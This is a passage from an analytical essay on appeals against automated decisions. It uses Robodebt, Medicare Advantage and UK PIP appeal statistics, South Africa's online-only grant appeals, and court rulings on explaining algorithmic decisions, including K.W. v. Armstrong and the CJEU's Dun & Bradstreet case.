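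The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and rejected what it treated as a closing observation on the secrecy of Cabinet documents. It also committed the government to a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The main change so far is to appeals. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024.

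Kyrou explained the new tribunal's powers while the legislation was still before Parliament. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic issues in its caseload and must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must normally take into account in similar cases. Kyrou thinks that with these powers the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a decision by the panel. Judging by *Masterton*, it could have done so by giving the applicant everything she asked for, which would have left little to decide.

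Carney is more cautious. He thinks the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors and are promising but untested against systemic harm. He also considers the guarantees of transparency inadequate. He argues that, under the reforms as they stood when he wrote in 2026, the workings of a new scheme like Robodebt would again remain secret.

The Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, was another check that failed. In April 2017 he reported that the system complied with the law and policy, and ministers used his report for years to answer critics. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and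 Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during his investigation in 2017. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. A reviewer who depends on the agency for information can be misled in the same way, whether the review takes place before a decision or after an appeal.

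### Was the unlawful rule to blame?

A supporter of appeals could object that Robodebt proves little about them, because the department used an unlawful formula. A program that applied the law correctly might have worked well without any officers.

The pilots support part of this objection. In 2015 the department ran a version of the scheme in which staff did the work by hand but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if nobody answered. An officer who has to follow that rule will charge Ben just as the program does, so human involvement protects people only if the official can look for evidence and act on it.

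But the use of the formula is hard to separate from the removal of officers. The department needed an average because it had stopped asking employers for the actual figures. Before Robodebt, it used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement that the result reflected their real income.

Parliament could have made the scheme lawful by changing the test for benefits from fortnightly to annual income. Ben would then have owed the A$5,200, and the program would have been right. The change would have been harsh, especially for past years, but the objection to it would have had nothing to do with automation. Alternatively, Parliament could have kept the fortnightly test and let the department presume even earnings whenever somebody failed to reply. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services claimed that the existing law already allowed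 something like this. Under such a law, if Ben never saw the letter, the department would have taken the money lawfully but wrongly, because he would still have been entitled to every dollar he received.

In a similar thought experiment, Carney imagines a future scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and doubts that the safeguards in place before the reforms would have ended it without a change of government. The courts stopped Robodebt on a point of law after tribunal decisions, the media and parliamentary committees had failed to stop it. The scheme's illegality was therefore lucky for the people it harmed, because it gave their lawyers a way to defeat the whole method.

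HMRC's Child Benefit checks, described earlier, did not average income, but they still led to suspended payments for thousands of eligible families after HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. In both countries, the agency stopped checking evidence it could obtain itself and asked the public to supply it. Robodebt is therefore a strong argument against automating a decision before anyone has established the facts. It is much weaker evidence about appeals against decisions for which an agency, or its program, has gathered proper evidence first.

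### What a burden rule does to people who stay silent

Any system that relies on objections needs a rule for cases in which nobody objects. Lawmakers can choose among several rules, which treat people who don't object very differently.

- **The agency must prove its case.** Silence costs the person nothing. The agency has to find evidence elsewhere or drop the matter. The *Amato* declaration has this effect on debts based only on averaging.
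- **The agency must investigate before it may presume.** It first has to use its own powers, for example by asking employers. It can hold silence against the person only if that fails.
- **A data match is enough unless the person rebuts it.** Anyone who says nothing loses, as under Robodebt.
- **The person must prove entitlement from the outset.** This suits a new application, because applicants know that they are asking for something and usually have the facts. When an agency applies it to a benefit already in payment, people can lose the benefit by missing a letter.
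- **The inference is conclusive.** The law treats the average as the person's income, whatever the payslips show. Silent people are no worse off than people who answer, because no evidence can change the result, and an appeal on the facts is useless to either.

An invented example shows how much the choice among the first three rules matters. Suppose an agency suspects 10,000 people of having been overpaid and 6,000 do not answer, the same proportion as in the Australian pilots. Suppose also that 2,000 of those 6,000 owe nothing, which is close to the share in the department's other payment area, and that employers' records would correctly settle four out of five cases.

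| Rule | Silent people charged wrongly | Real debts the agency fails to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Agency must prove its case, but doesn't ask employers | 0 | 4,000 |
| Agency must prove its case and asks employers | 0 | 800 |
| Agency asks employers, then presumes the rest are debts | 400 | 0 |
| Agency presumes a debt in every case | 2,000 | 0 |

Asking employers takes up to 6,000 enquiries, many of which a program could send without an official's involvement. The answers reduce the disputed group from 6,000 people to 1,200, and the burden of proof then matters only for those 1,200.

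For whoever remains, the choice depends on how often silent people turn out to be in the right. Let w be the share of them who owe nothing, H the harm of charging one of these people, and D the loss from letting one real debt go. Presuming a debt does less harm overall than dropping the cases only if

w × H < (1 − w) × D

If a third of the people who don't respond owe nothing, presuming that they all owe a debt is justified only if the harm of a wrong charge is less than twice the loss from a missed debt. That seems unlikely when the person is living on benefits and the agency wants thousands of dollars. If only one in a hundred owes nothing, the presumption is much easier to defend.

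An agency can estimate w before it adopts a rule by randomly selecting a few hundred people who did not respond and having officers find out what they actually earned. The Department of Human Services could have done this with the roughly 60% of people who did not make contact in its 2015 pilots.

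## Who appeals and who does not

A random sample of people who stayed silent, like the one the Australian department could have drawn, would also show how well an appeals process works. The comparison between appeals and routine review depended on the share of people with wrong decisions who appeal, which the first invented example set at 10%. Official statistics can't supply that figure because nobody knows which unchallenged decisions were wrong. They do show the share of all decisions that people dispute, which is usually small.

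### Four sets of figures

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need the insurer's advance approval for some kinds of care, such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions.

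Appeals are much rarer among Americans who buy their own insurance on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld about two-thirds of the refusals they appealed. The claims are for care the patient has already received, and many refusals probably cost the patient nothing. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. A claim also counts as refused if the doctor files a new one and the insurer pays that instead.

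The UK's Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the costs of a long-term illness or disability. Officials decide new claims, usually after a health assessment, so PIP figures show how many people object to decisions made by a person. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a statistical bulletin from the Department for Work and Pensions, covers 3.6 million initial decisions in England and Wales between 2021 and 2025. Claimants who disagree must first ask the department to reconsider, and they did so in 20% of cases. The department changed 16% of the awards it reconsidered. An independent tribunal overturned 65% of the decisions that reached a hearing. Overall, claimants appealed against 7% of the initial decisions, and the tribunal overturned 3% of all initial decisions at a hearing.

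The PIP total includes the 54% of people who received an award, some of whom had no reason to dispute the decision. If only people who received no award had asked for reconsideration, 43% of them would have done so and about 15% would have appealed. The true shares are lower because people also dispute awards they consider too small.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets social media users complain to a platform that removes their post or suspends their account. In the law's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not give the total number of decisions, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found 630 million by eight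 large platforms in the EU's database for the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post on a personal blog, compiled complaints from the platforms' own reports for the same months. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube account for about 37.7 million of them, which suggests that users contested roughly 6% of decisions. This figure is approximate because some complaints will concern earlier decisions, and Trujillo and colleagues found that some platforms' database entries conflicted with their reports.

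| Decisions | Total | Share disputed | Share of disputed decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests refused, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims refused, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | about 34% |
| UK PIP, initial decisions including awards, 2021–25: reconsideration | 3.6 million | 20% | 16% |
| The same PIP decisions: tribunal appeal | 3.6 million | 7% | 65% of those heard |
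| Large social media platforms in the EU, July–December 2025 | 630 million | about 6% | about 35% |

People help make some of these decisions, so the figures are only a guide to what would happen if a right to appeal replaced routine review. Doctors can also appeal for Medicare Advantage patients, an advantage most benefit claimants lack.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The people who appeal a Medicare Advantage refusal are not a random sample of the people refused. Those with strong cases, or with a doctor who knows the rules, are probably more likely to appeal. The table therefore does not show that insurers get four out of five refusals wrong.

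The same reversal rate can therefore come from a good system or a bad one. Suppose two insurers each refuse 10,000 requests, and their reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| Invented figures | Careful insurer | Careless insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 250 | 6,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 50 | 50 |
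| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 50 | 5,800 |

A regulator who sees only the appeals can't tell these insurers apart, because both receive 250 appeals and lose 200. But four in five of the careful insurer's wronged patients appeal, compared with only one in thirty of the careless insurer's.

The published figures do set limits on the error rate. Let p be the share of refusals that people appeal against, v the share of those appeals that succeed, and e the share of all refusals that are wrong. If reviewers are always right, every reversal is an error and every failed appeal is a correct refusal, so

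p × v ≤ e ≤ 1 − p × (1 − v)

The error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 98% for Medicare Advantage in 2024, and from 0.1% to 99.8% for HealthCare.gov plans.

Even the lower limit needs careful interpretation, because a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. As KFF points out, the doctor may have left out a document that justified the treatment and sent it in with the appeal. In that case, the insurer's first decision was right on the evidence it had, although the patient was entitled to the treatment all along.

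The share of errors that appeals correct is the share of refusals appealed, times the share of appeals that succeed, divided by the share of refusals that were wrong. If 10% of Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong, appeals would have corrected 93% of the errors, far more than routine review would be expected to correct. If half were wrong, appeals would have corrected 19%. A routine check that catches 30% of errors would do better than these appeals if more than about 31% of refusals were wrong. Whether appeals do better than routine review here therefore depends on the error rate among all refusals, which cannot be worked out from appeals alone.

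Differences in the reversal rate are also hard to interpret. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5% of refusals of medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of refusals and won 26.3% of the appeals. We would expect this pattern if only people with the strongest cases appeal when appeals are rare. But among the private insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest reversal rate, 51%.

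The reversal rate also depends on how reviewers work. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions began contacting claimants for more evidence when it reconsidered PIP decisions. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December, and better evidence seems a likelier explanation than a sudden drop in the quality of first decisions. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers reversed 67% of contested refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, against 47% in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal marketplace. These figures cover only non-urgent requests to large insurers, so the 67% isn't directly comparable with the previous year's 80.7%. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an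 independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely at the first appeal.

Some reversals have nothing to do with the merits of the decision. EU users who lose a platform's internal appeal can take the dispute to an outside body, and in Maynard's tally the platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in the second half of 2025. But one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many such rulings. They are evidence that platforms fail to cooperate, but they don't establish whether the content broke the rules.

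### Reasons for staying silent

Before people appeal, they have to realise that something has gone wrong. The legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat divided the start of a dispute into three successive steps, naming (recognising an injury), blaming (holding somebody responsible for it) and claiming (asking for a remedy). Anna takes the first two steps as soon as she opens the letter about her child allowance. A patient told that a scan isn't medically necessary may never take the first, because the insurer sounds authoritative.

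People who do recognise the mistake may not know they can do anything about it. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. The share who thought they had this right was 58% for Medicare, 45% for Medicaid and 34% for marketplace plans. Only one in ten of those who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

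Appealing also takes effort. Public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burden of dealing with the state into learning the rules, complying with them, and the stress and stigma of the process. All of this is part of c, the cost of appealing in the earlier model. The PIP figures show how the effort can wear people down when there are several stages. Of completed reconsiderations, 84% left the award unchanged, but only 34% were followed by an appeal. So around six in ten of those who got no change seem to have stopped there, although some may still appeal. Their chances at the tribunal may have been worse than the 65% success rate of those who reached a hearing, but it's unlikely that all of them had weak cases.

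Some people also don't appeal because they fear making things worse. A reconsideration can change the level of a PIP award, which may worry a claimant who has received part of what they asked for. Platforms can penalise people who repeatedly make baseless complaints. By Maynard's count, they imposed about 1.65 million suspensions for this in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. YouTube reversed fewer than one in ten of the decisions its users contested. Some of the suspended users were surely abusing the system, but a user who isn't sure what counts as baseless may not risk complaining.

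Other people don't appeal because they expect no answer. Lyons and colleagues summarise Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against the removal of their content and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others assumed that the platform wouldn't reply. That assumption seems reasonable, since those who did appeal complained of missing instructions, appeals that achieved nothing and the lack of a human to talk to. Nearly half of the respondents had appealed, whereas only 6% of decisions were appealed in the EU figures, so the respondents probably cared more than most people about losing a post.

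People may also choose not to appeal because the decision hardly matters to them. Someone whose comment on a video is removed can sensibly let it go, so the low appeal rate on platforms is less worrying than the same rate would be for disability benefits.

The insurers' figures can't show whether people who are poor, disabled or not fluent in the official language appeal less often, because they give only totals for each insurer or contract. There are reasons to suspect that they do. For example, psychiatric disorders are the main condition in 40% of PIP assessments, and anxiety or depression can make a dispute with a government department much harder to face. The clearest evidence on who doesn't appeal concerns internet access.

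### South Africa's online-only appeals

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that people have been able to apply only online since April 2022. A program checks their bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the regulations treat its decision as final. Anyone who appeals must also do so online.

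The program can mistake any deposit for income. In Daily Maverick, two staff members of a legal centre that took part in the later court case describe an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. The program rejects the application because of these deposits, without giving the applicant a chance to explain. As with Anna's missing flight, the record is accurate but the program draws the wrong conclusion from it. Any official who heard about the funeral would understand, but the applicant first needs a phone, data and enough skill to file the appeal.

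The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes this to the new application process. But the regulations also lowered the income limit, so an unknown part of the fall must have come from the program correctly applying the lower limit.

Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign #PayTheGrants, took the government to court. allAfrica (2026) reports their claims that the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals fail. If these litigants' figures are roughly right, a low reversal rate, like a high one, is weak evidence of how accurate the original decisions were. If a third of the people who appealed had wrong decisions, reversing only 1% of cases would correct at most about 3% of those errors. Such odds also discourage appeals, because a 1% chance of one month's grant is worth R3.70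 on average, which probably does not justify the effort.

The statistics also leave out people who never manage to apply because they can't get online. These people receive no refusal, so they aren't counted as wrongly refused or as failing to appeal. If the website became harder to use and only confident applicants finished the form, the share of refused applicants who appeal would look better.

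In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners, finding that the regulations put up barriers that excluded eligible people (High Court of South Africa, 2025). It ordered the government to accept applications in person, according to allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold*. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excluded vulnerable people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough. They reserved judgment. The government warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

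### When wrongful refusal pays

As that sum shows, low take-up affects public spending as well as the people concerned. A government that refuses eligible applicants saves money, and it keeps the savings unless they appeal and win. According to allAfrica, the two campaign groups accuse the South African government of deliberately using administrative barriers to keep spending down. The government argues that the High Court treated a temporary grant with a limited budget as a general anti-poverty programme.

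Managers can end up choosing a program that wrongly refuses more people without intending to. If they compare two versions by how much each saves, the one that refuses more eligible people will look better, and the few successful appeals will barely reduce its advantage.

Let g be the money the agency saves with each refusal. With take-up a and success rate r as before, and leaving aside the cost of handling appeals, the agency keeps on average g × (1 − a × r) from a wrongful refusal. With a saving of 1,000 euros, 10% take-up and an 80% chance of success, it keeps 920 euros. Repaying the people who win does not change this. To remove the profit, somebody would have to charge the agency for each reversal an amount F, where

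F = g × (1 − a × r) ÷ (a × r)

In the example, the charge F is 11,500 euros, more than eleven times the sum in dispute. If take-up rose to 37.5%, a charge of about 2,330 euros would be enough. Because reviewers sometimes reverse correct decisions, an agency afraid of a charge as large as 11,500 euros might start paying people who aren't entitled.

The US government is now testing an arrangement in which this incentive could be strong. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in six states on 1 January 2026. It requires prior approval for certain services in traditional Medicare, including skin substitutes for wounds, some pain treatments and electrical nerve stimulators. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, says the model will test whether technologies such as artificial intelligence can carry out these checks for services vulnerable to fraud or abuse, according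 to KFF.

That is a legitimate aim. An earlier Medicare scheme that required prior approval for regular non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years. The difficulty with WISeR is how the government pays for the checks. According to the opinion piece in The Contrarian that criticised automated refusals, the contractors receive a share of the savings from their denials. If so, a contractor earns money from wrongful refusals as well as correct ones, whether software or a doctor makes the final decision.

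A rule that took back a contractor's share of the savings after a successful appeal would help only if people appealed. In traditional Medicare's existing schemes, patients and suppliers appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, so fewer than 2% of refusals were overturned. At those rates, a contractor would keep its share of the savings from more than 98% of refusals, though WISeR covers other services and may draw more appeals.

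## What a person must be told in order to contest a decision

Some people with a good case never appeal because nobody has told them enough to recognise the mistake. A patient who reads that her scan is not medically necessary can't tell whether the insurer lost a page of her records, applied the wrong rule or got it right.

To find a mistake and explain it to a reviewer, a person needs to know four things. The first is that a machine made the decision, because under laws like the UK's that is what entitles them to a human review. They also need to know which data the machine used, which rule it applied or which factors counted most, and how, where and by when to object.

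The data and the rule are of little use without each other. Australians who confirmed their yearly income in reply to a Robodebt letter had seen the data, but nobody had told them that the program would spread the total evenly. If Anna's agency tells her only that it has a record of her January flight and none of a return, she may not see why that matters. If it tells her only that the allowance ends after twelve weeks abroad, she won't know why the agency thinks she was away that long, when she was gone for ten days. Once she has both, she can see that she must prove she came home.

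### Information about the decision itself

Under the ICO's draft guidance, UK organisations must explain the outcome of each significant automated decision, how they reached it and what its effect is, and tell the person how to object. Repeating a privacy notice isn't enough, because it describes in general terms how the system works. A loan applicant, for example, might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Organisations should also disclose whether another organisation's data influenced the result.

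The ICO adds that unclear information can lead people to use their rights unnecessarily, which makes work for the organisation. If so, a clear notice helps with the sorting that Shavell's model of appeals relies on, in which people appeal mainly when the decision was wrong. An applicant who learns that the lender refused her over a court judgment may accept the decision if she remembers the judgment, but will object if she has never been to court.

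### A cut that the judge could not explain

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge stopped Idaho from cutting disabled people's benefits until it explained the cuts properly. The case concerns adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Medicaid pays for their care up to an annual budget. An assessor visits each person and fills in a form of about six pages on needs such as help with eating and dressing. A program then calculates the budget from the answers and generates the notice letter.

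The state's letter gave the new budget and a general description of the calculation. The state enclosed the completed form and the spreadsheet but gave no reason for any change. It argued that people could work out the reason by comparing these papers with the previous year's. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012), Judge Lynn Winmill tried this with the papers of a woman, K.S., and could not find out why her budget had fallen from $42,887.07 to $34,218.66. Her condition did not seem to have changed, although the form had changed.

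The state had therefore disclosed the data and much of the formula, but its notice was still inadequate. Federal rules require an agency to give its reasons, and Winmill held that people need them to decide whether to challenge a cut. He asked for a brief summary of what had changed, both in the person's circumstances and in the state's rules or formulas. People need to know which it was because a person can dispute an assessor's mistaken note that she can now do her own laundry, but if her budget fell because Medicaid now pays less for hearing loss, she has to dispute the rule.

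The state objected that it would need two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. Winmill thought the state had overstated the cost. A former assessor testified that listing and explaining the changes in a person's needs would take 30 minutes at most. For the roughly 3,600 people in the programme, that comes to no more than 1,800 hours a year, about one full-time job. Officials would also have to describe changes to the rules, but they could write most of those descriptions once for everybody.

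The state's second version of the notice had the same flaw. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the order that protected people's budgets. The court agreed, Courthouse News reported, that due process, the US constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, requires an agency to explain its reasons in enough detail for the person to prepare a response. The poor notice was itself a violation, so the plaintiffs did not first have to prove that any particular budget was wrong.

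People also need to know what a reviewer will accept as grounds for changing a decision. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), a manager who reviewed a budget could raise it only if the person's "health and safety" required it. The later settlement provided for clearer notices, copies of assessment records, and a written standard for what people must show to get more money, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The ACLU of Idaho, the group behind the lawsuit, reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state has yet to introduce a fair new system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

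### A refused phone contract and a trade secret

In the leading EU case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a very good score, which contradicted the refusal.

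In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. The main purpose is to let them give their side and contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person who brought the case how far different data would have changed the result.

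Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The court ruled out such blanket refusals. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The ruling may not help someone who has to appeal quickly. It concerns the right of access, so people have to request the explanation, and an organisation normally has a month to reply. Idaho's proposed letter gave people 28 days from the date of mailing to appeal, although federal rules let a state allow up to 90. Someone in the EU with a deadline like Idaho's could miss it while waiting for an explanation.

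CK may also be unable to check the explanation she gets. The Vienna court's expert had listed what she would need, including the formula, the value it gave to each of her characteristics, and other scores from the six months before and after hers. The EU court did not require these, but it held that the agency must explain why the two results differed, and it pointed out that people have a separate right to check their own data. CK would still largely have to rely on the agency's own account of how its program worked. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling more than five years later, which few people would do over a €10 phone contract.

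### "Had your income been higher"

The kind of explanation that the EU court suggested is known as a counterfactual explanation. It tells people what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Suppose a lender's program scores applicants with the formula

score = 2 × income − 5 × repayments

where income and repayments on existing loans are in hundreds of euros a month, and the lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. According to its records, Carla earns €2,500 and repays €400, so her score is 50 − 20 = 30. The lender could truthfully tell her either of two things:

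- Had your income been €3,000, you would have qualified (60 − 20 = 40).
- Had your repayments been €200, you would have qualified (50 − 10 = 40).

If the records are correct, both sentences help Carla with recourse, since she can look for a better-paid job or pay off a loan before she applies again. But suppose she finished paying for her car in March and now repays only €200. She can see from the sentence about repayments that the lender has made a mistake. If she got only the sentence about income, she would conclude that she has to earn more, and she might never learn that she already qualified.

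Programs that generate these explanations usually look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Measured in euros, that is the €200 cut in Carla's repayments. Measured in percentages, it is the rise in her income, which is 20%, compared with a 50% cut in repayments. Whether she discovers the mistake could therefore depend on which measure the program uses, a setting that nobody at the lender thought about.

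*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) explains why a method that works for recourse often fails for contestation. Recourse concerns a future decision, on which the lender and the applicant can cooperate, whereas contestation concerns a past one, and the lender may prefer that the applicant doesn't find the fault. Since many counterfactuals are true at once, the lender can choose one that doesn't reveal it. For mistakes in the data, Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether they are correct. A line reading "monthly repayments: €400" would have been enough for Carla to spot the error.

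Discrimination is harder to detect. The counterfactuals that would expose it involve characteristics such as race, sex and age, which designers of recourse tools have reason to leave out because people can't change them. Changing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A program might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, yet accept her if she were a white man. If each characteristic has just one alternative, testing every combination takes 7 counterfactuals for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

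Even the right counterfactual may be useless without expert knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital program that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan and vegans often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the hospital tells him that the prediction depends on his diet, he can use this to object only if he understands how diet, iron and fatigue are connected. Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the program a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker.

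### Starting a review and winning one

Huang and Grote also separate information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. They expect an explanation to provide only the first kind, which must show a serious possibility of error. Seeing the wrong figure is enough for Carla to ask for a review, and a bank statement should be enough to overturn the decision. Under the UK's Article 22C she can get a human review without any evidence, but she has little reason to ask for one without some sign of a mistake.

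Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define more formally what it means for a decision to be wrong. Suppose the lender wants to lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ, say 80%. The decision that Carla's true data justify is

approve if p(x) > τ

where x stands for her true data and p(x) for the real share of people with such data who repay. But the lender doesn't know either of these exactly. Its program in fact applies

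approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data on file and p̂ is the model's estimate. If the two rules give different answers, the decision is "epistemically contestable". The lender has broken its own policy, because its data or its model is wrong.

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it is wrong about the person herself. If only 70% of people like Carla repay, refusing her a loan follows the policy, even if she would have repaid in full. She can't prove in advance that she would repay. Anna is in a better position because she can already prove where she lives.

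Freiesleben and his colleagues prove that counterfactuals and two other common kinds of explanation usually can't establish either kind of error. Suppose Carla learns that the program would have approved somebody almost identical to her. One of the two decisions looks wrong, but the wrong one may be the approval. The explanation reveals a mistake somewhere near her case, which is a reason to look more closely but not a reason to lend her the money.

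They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. One is proof that a figure on file is wrong and that the correct figure changes the result. Another is relevant information that the program never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The third is disagreement about Carla among models that are equally accurate overall, which can arise because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve her and 70 would refuse, a model picked at random from these has an estimated 30% or greater chance of deciding her case wrongly.

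Disagreement between models seems a better reason to start a review than to reverse a decision. The 30% is the smaller of the two groups, so it can never exceed 50%. The lender would also have to train many models it doesn't intend to use. Proof of wrong data takes much less work to produce and is more conclusive, and a lender can hardly reply that its own model would have misjudged the correct data.

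Freiesleben and his colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence, including the chance to test a program with different inputs. That goes well beyond what the EU court required in CK's case. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) explicitly proposes a right to run such tests, under which people could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data after an adverse decision. In one invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but wouldn't automatically lose the case.

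Stewart also analysed 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among the cases that had ended, claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made hardly any difference to the outcome. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

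These figures are weak support for a new right. Stewart coded every case alone, and the totals differ slightly between the paper's tables. Lawyers also tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and Stewart accepts that this selection almost certainly explains the pattern. Lawsuits are a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary claimant receives a decision letter.

### Rewriting a notice

Suppose Anna's agency had sent her this:

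> Following a review of your entitlement, you no longer meet the conditions for child allowance. Your payments have stopped. You may have a right of appeal.

An adequate version could read:

> We stopped your child allowance on 14 May. A computer program made this decision, and no official has looked at your case. We have a record of your flight abroad on 9 January but no record of a flight back, so the program concluded that you have been away for more than 12 weeks. It did not check payroll records or journeys by land or sea. The allowance normally stops after 12 weeks abroad, but you can be away for longer in some cases, for example to care for a dying relative. The program did not check whether you had such a reason. If you did, or if you came back sooner, you can ask for a review by 30 June by calling the number above or replying to this letter, and an official will look at your case.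 A payslip or a travel ticket will help, but you can ask for a review without either.

The sentences about what the program did not check may be the most useful. Anna can learn from them what evidence the agency lacks and send it, and a claimant with a dying mother can learn that the program did not take into account an exception in the law. An agency is also most likely to leave these sentences out, because they make its decision look weak.

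### When more information hides the fault

Agencies can't solve the problem just by adding information, because a longer letter is harder to read. Idaho's cover sheet described a spreadsheet with columns headed "Model Coefficient", "Lower Margin" and "Upper Margin". It explained that if the formula's figure differed from last year's budget by more than 25%, the program would use the lower or upper figure instead. A footnote gave an example, in which the formula produces $40,800 for the coming year:

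| Last year's budget | Difference | Budget the program assigns |
|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | −34% | $57,600 |
| $52,000 | −22% | $40,800 |
| $32,000 | +28% | $24,000 |

The person in the last row had $32,000 last year. Under the formula, this person now needs $8,800 more, but the program cuts the budget by $8,000. The state presumably wanted the rule to soften sudden changes, but in this example it does the opposite. The state had disclosed the problem in a footnote that few of the people affected were likely to notice.

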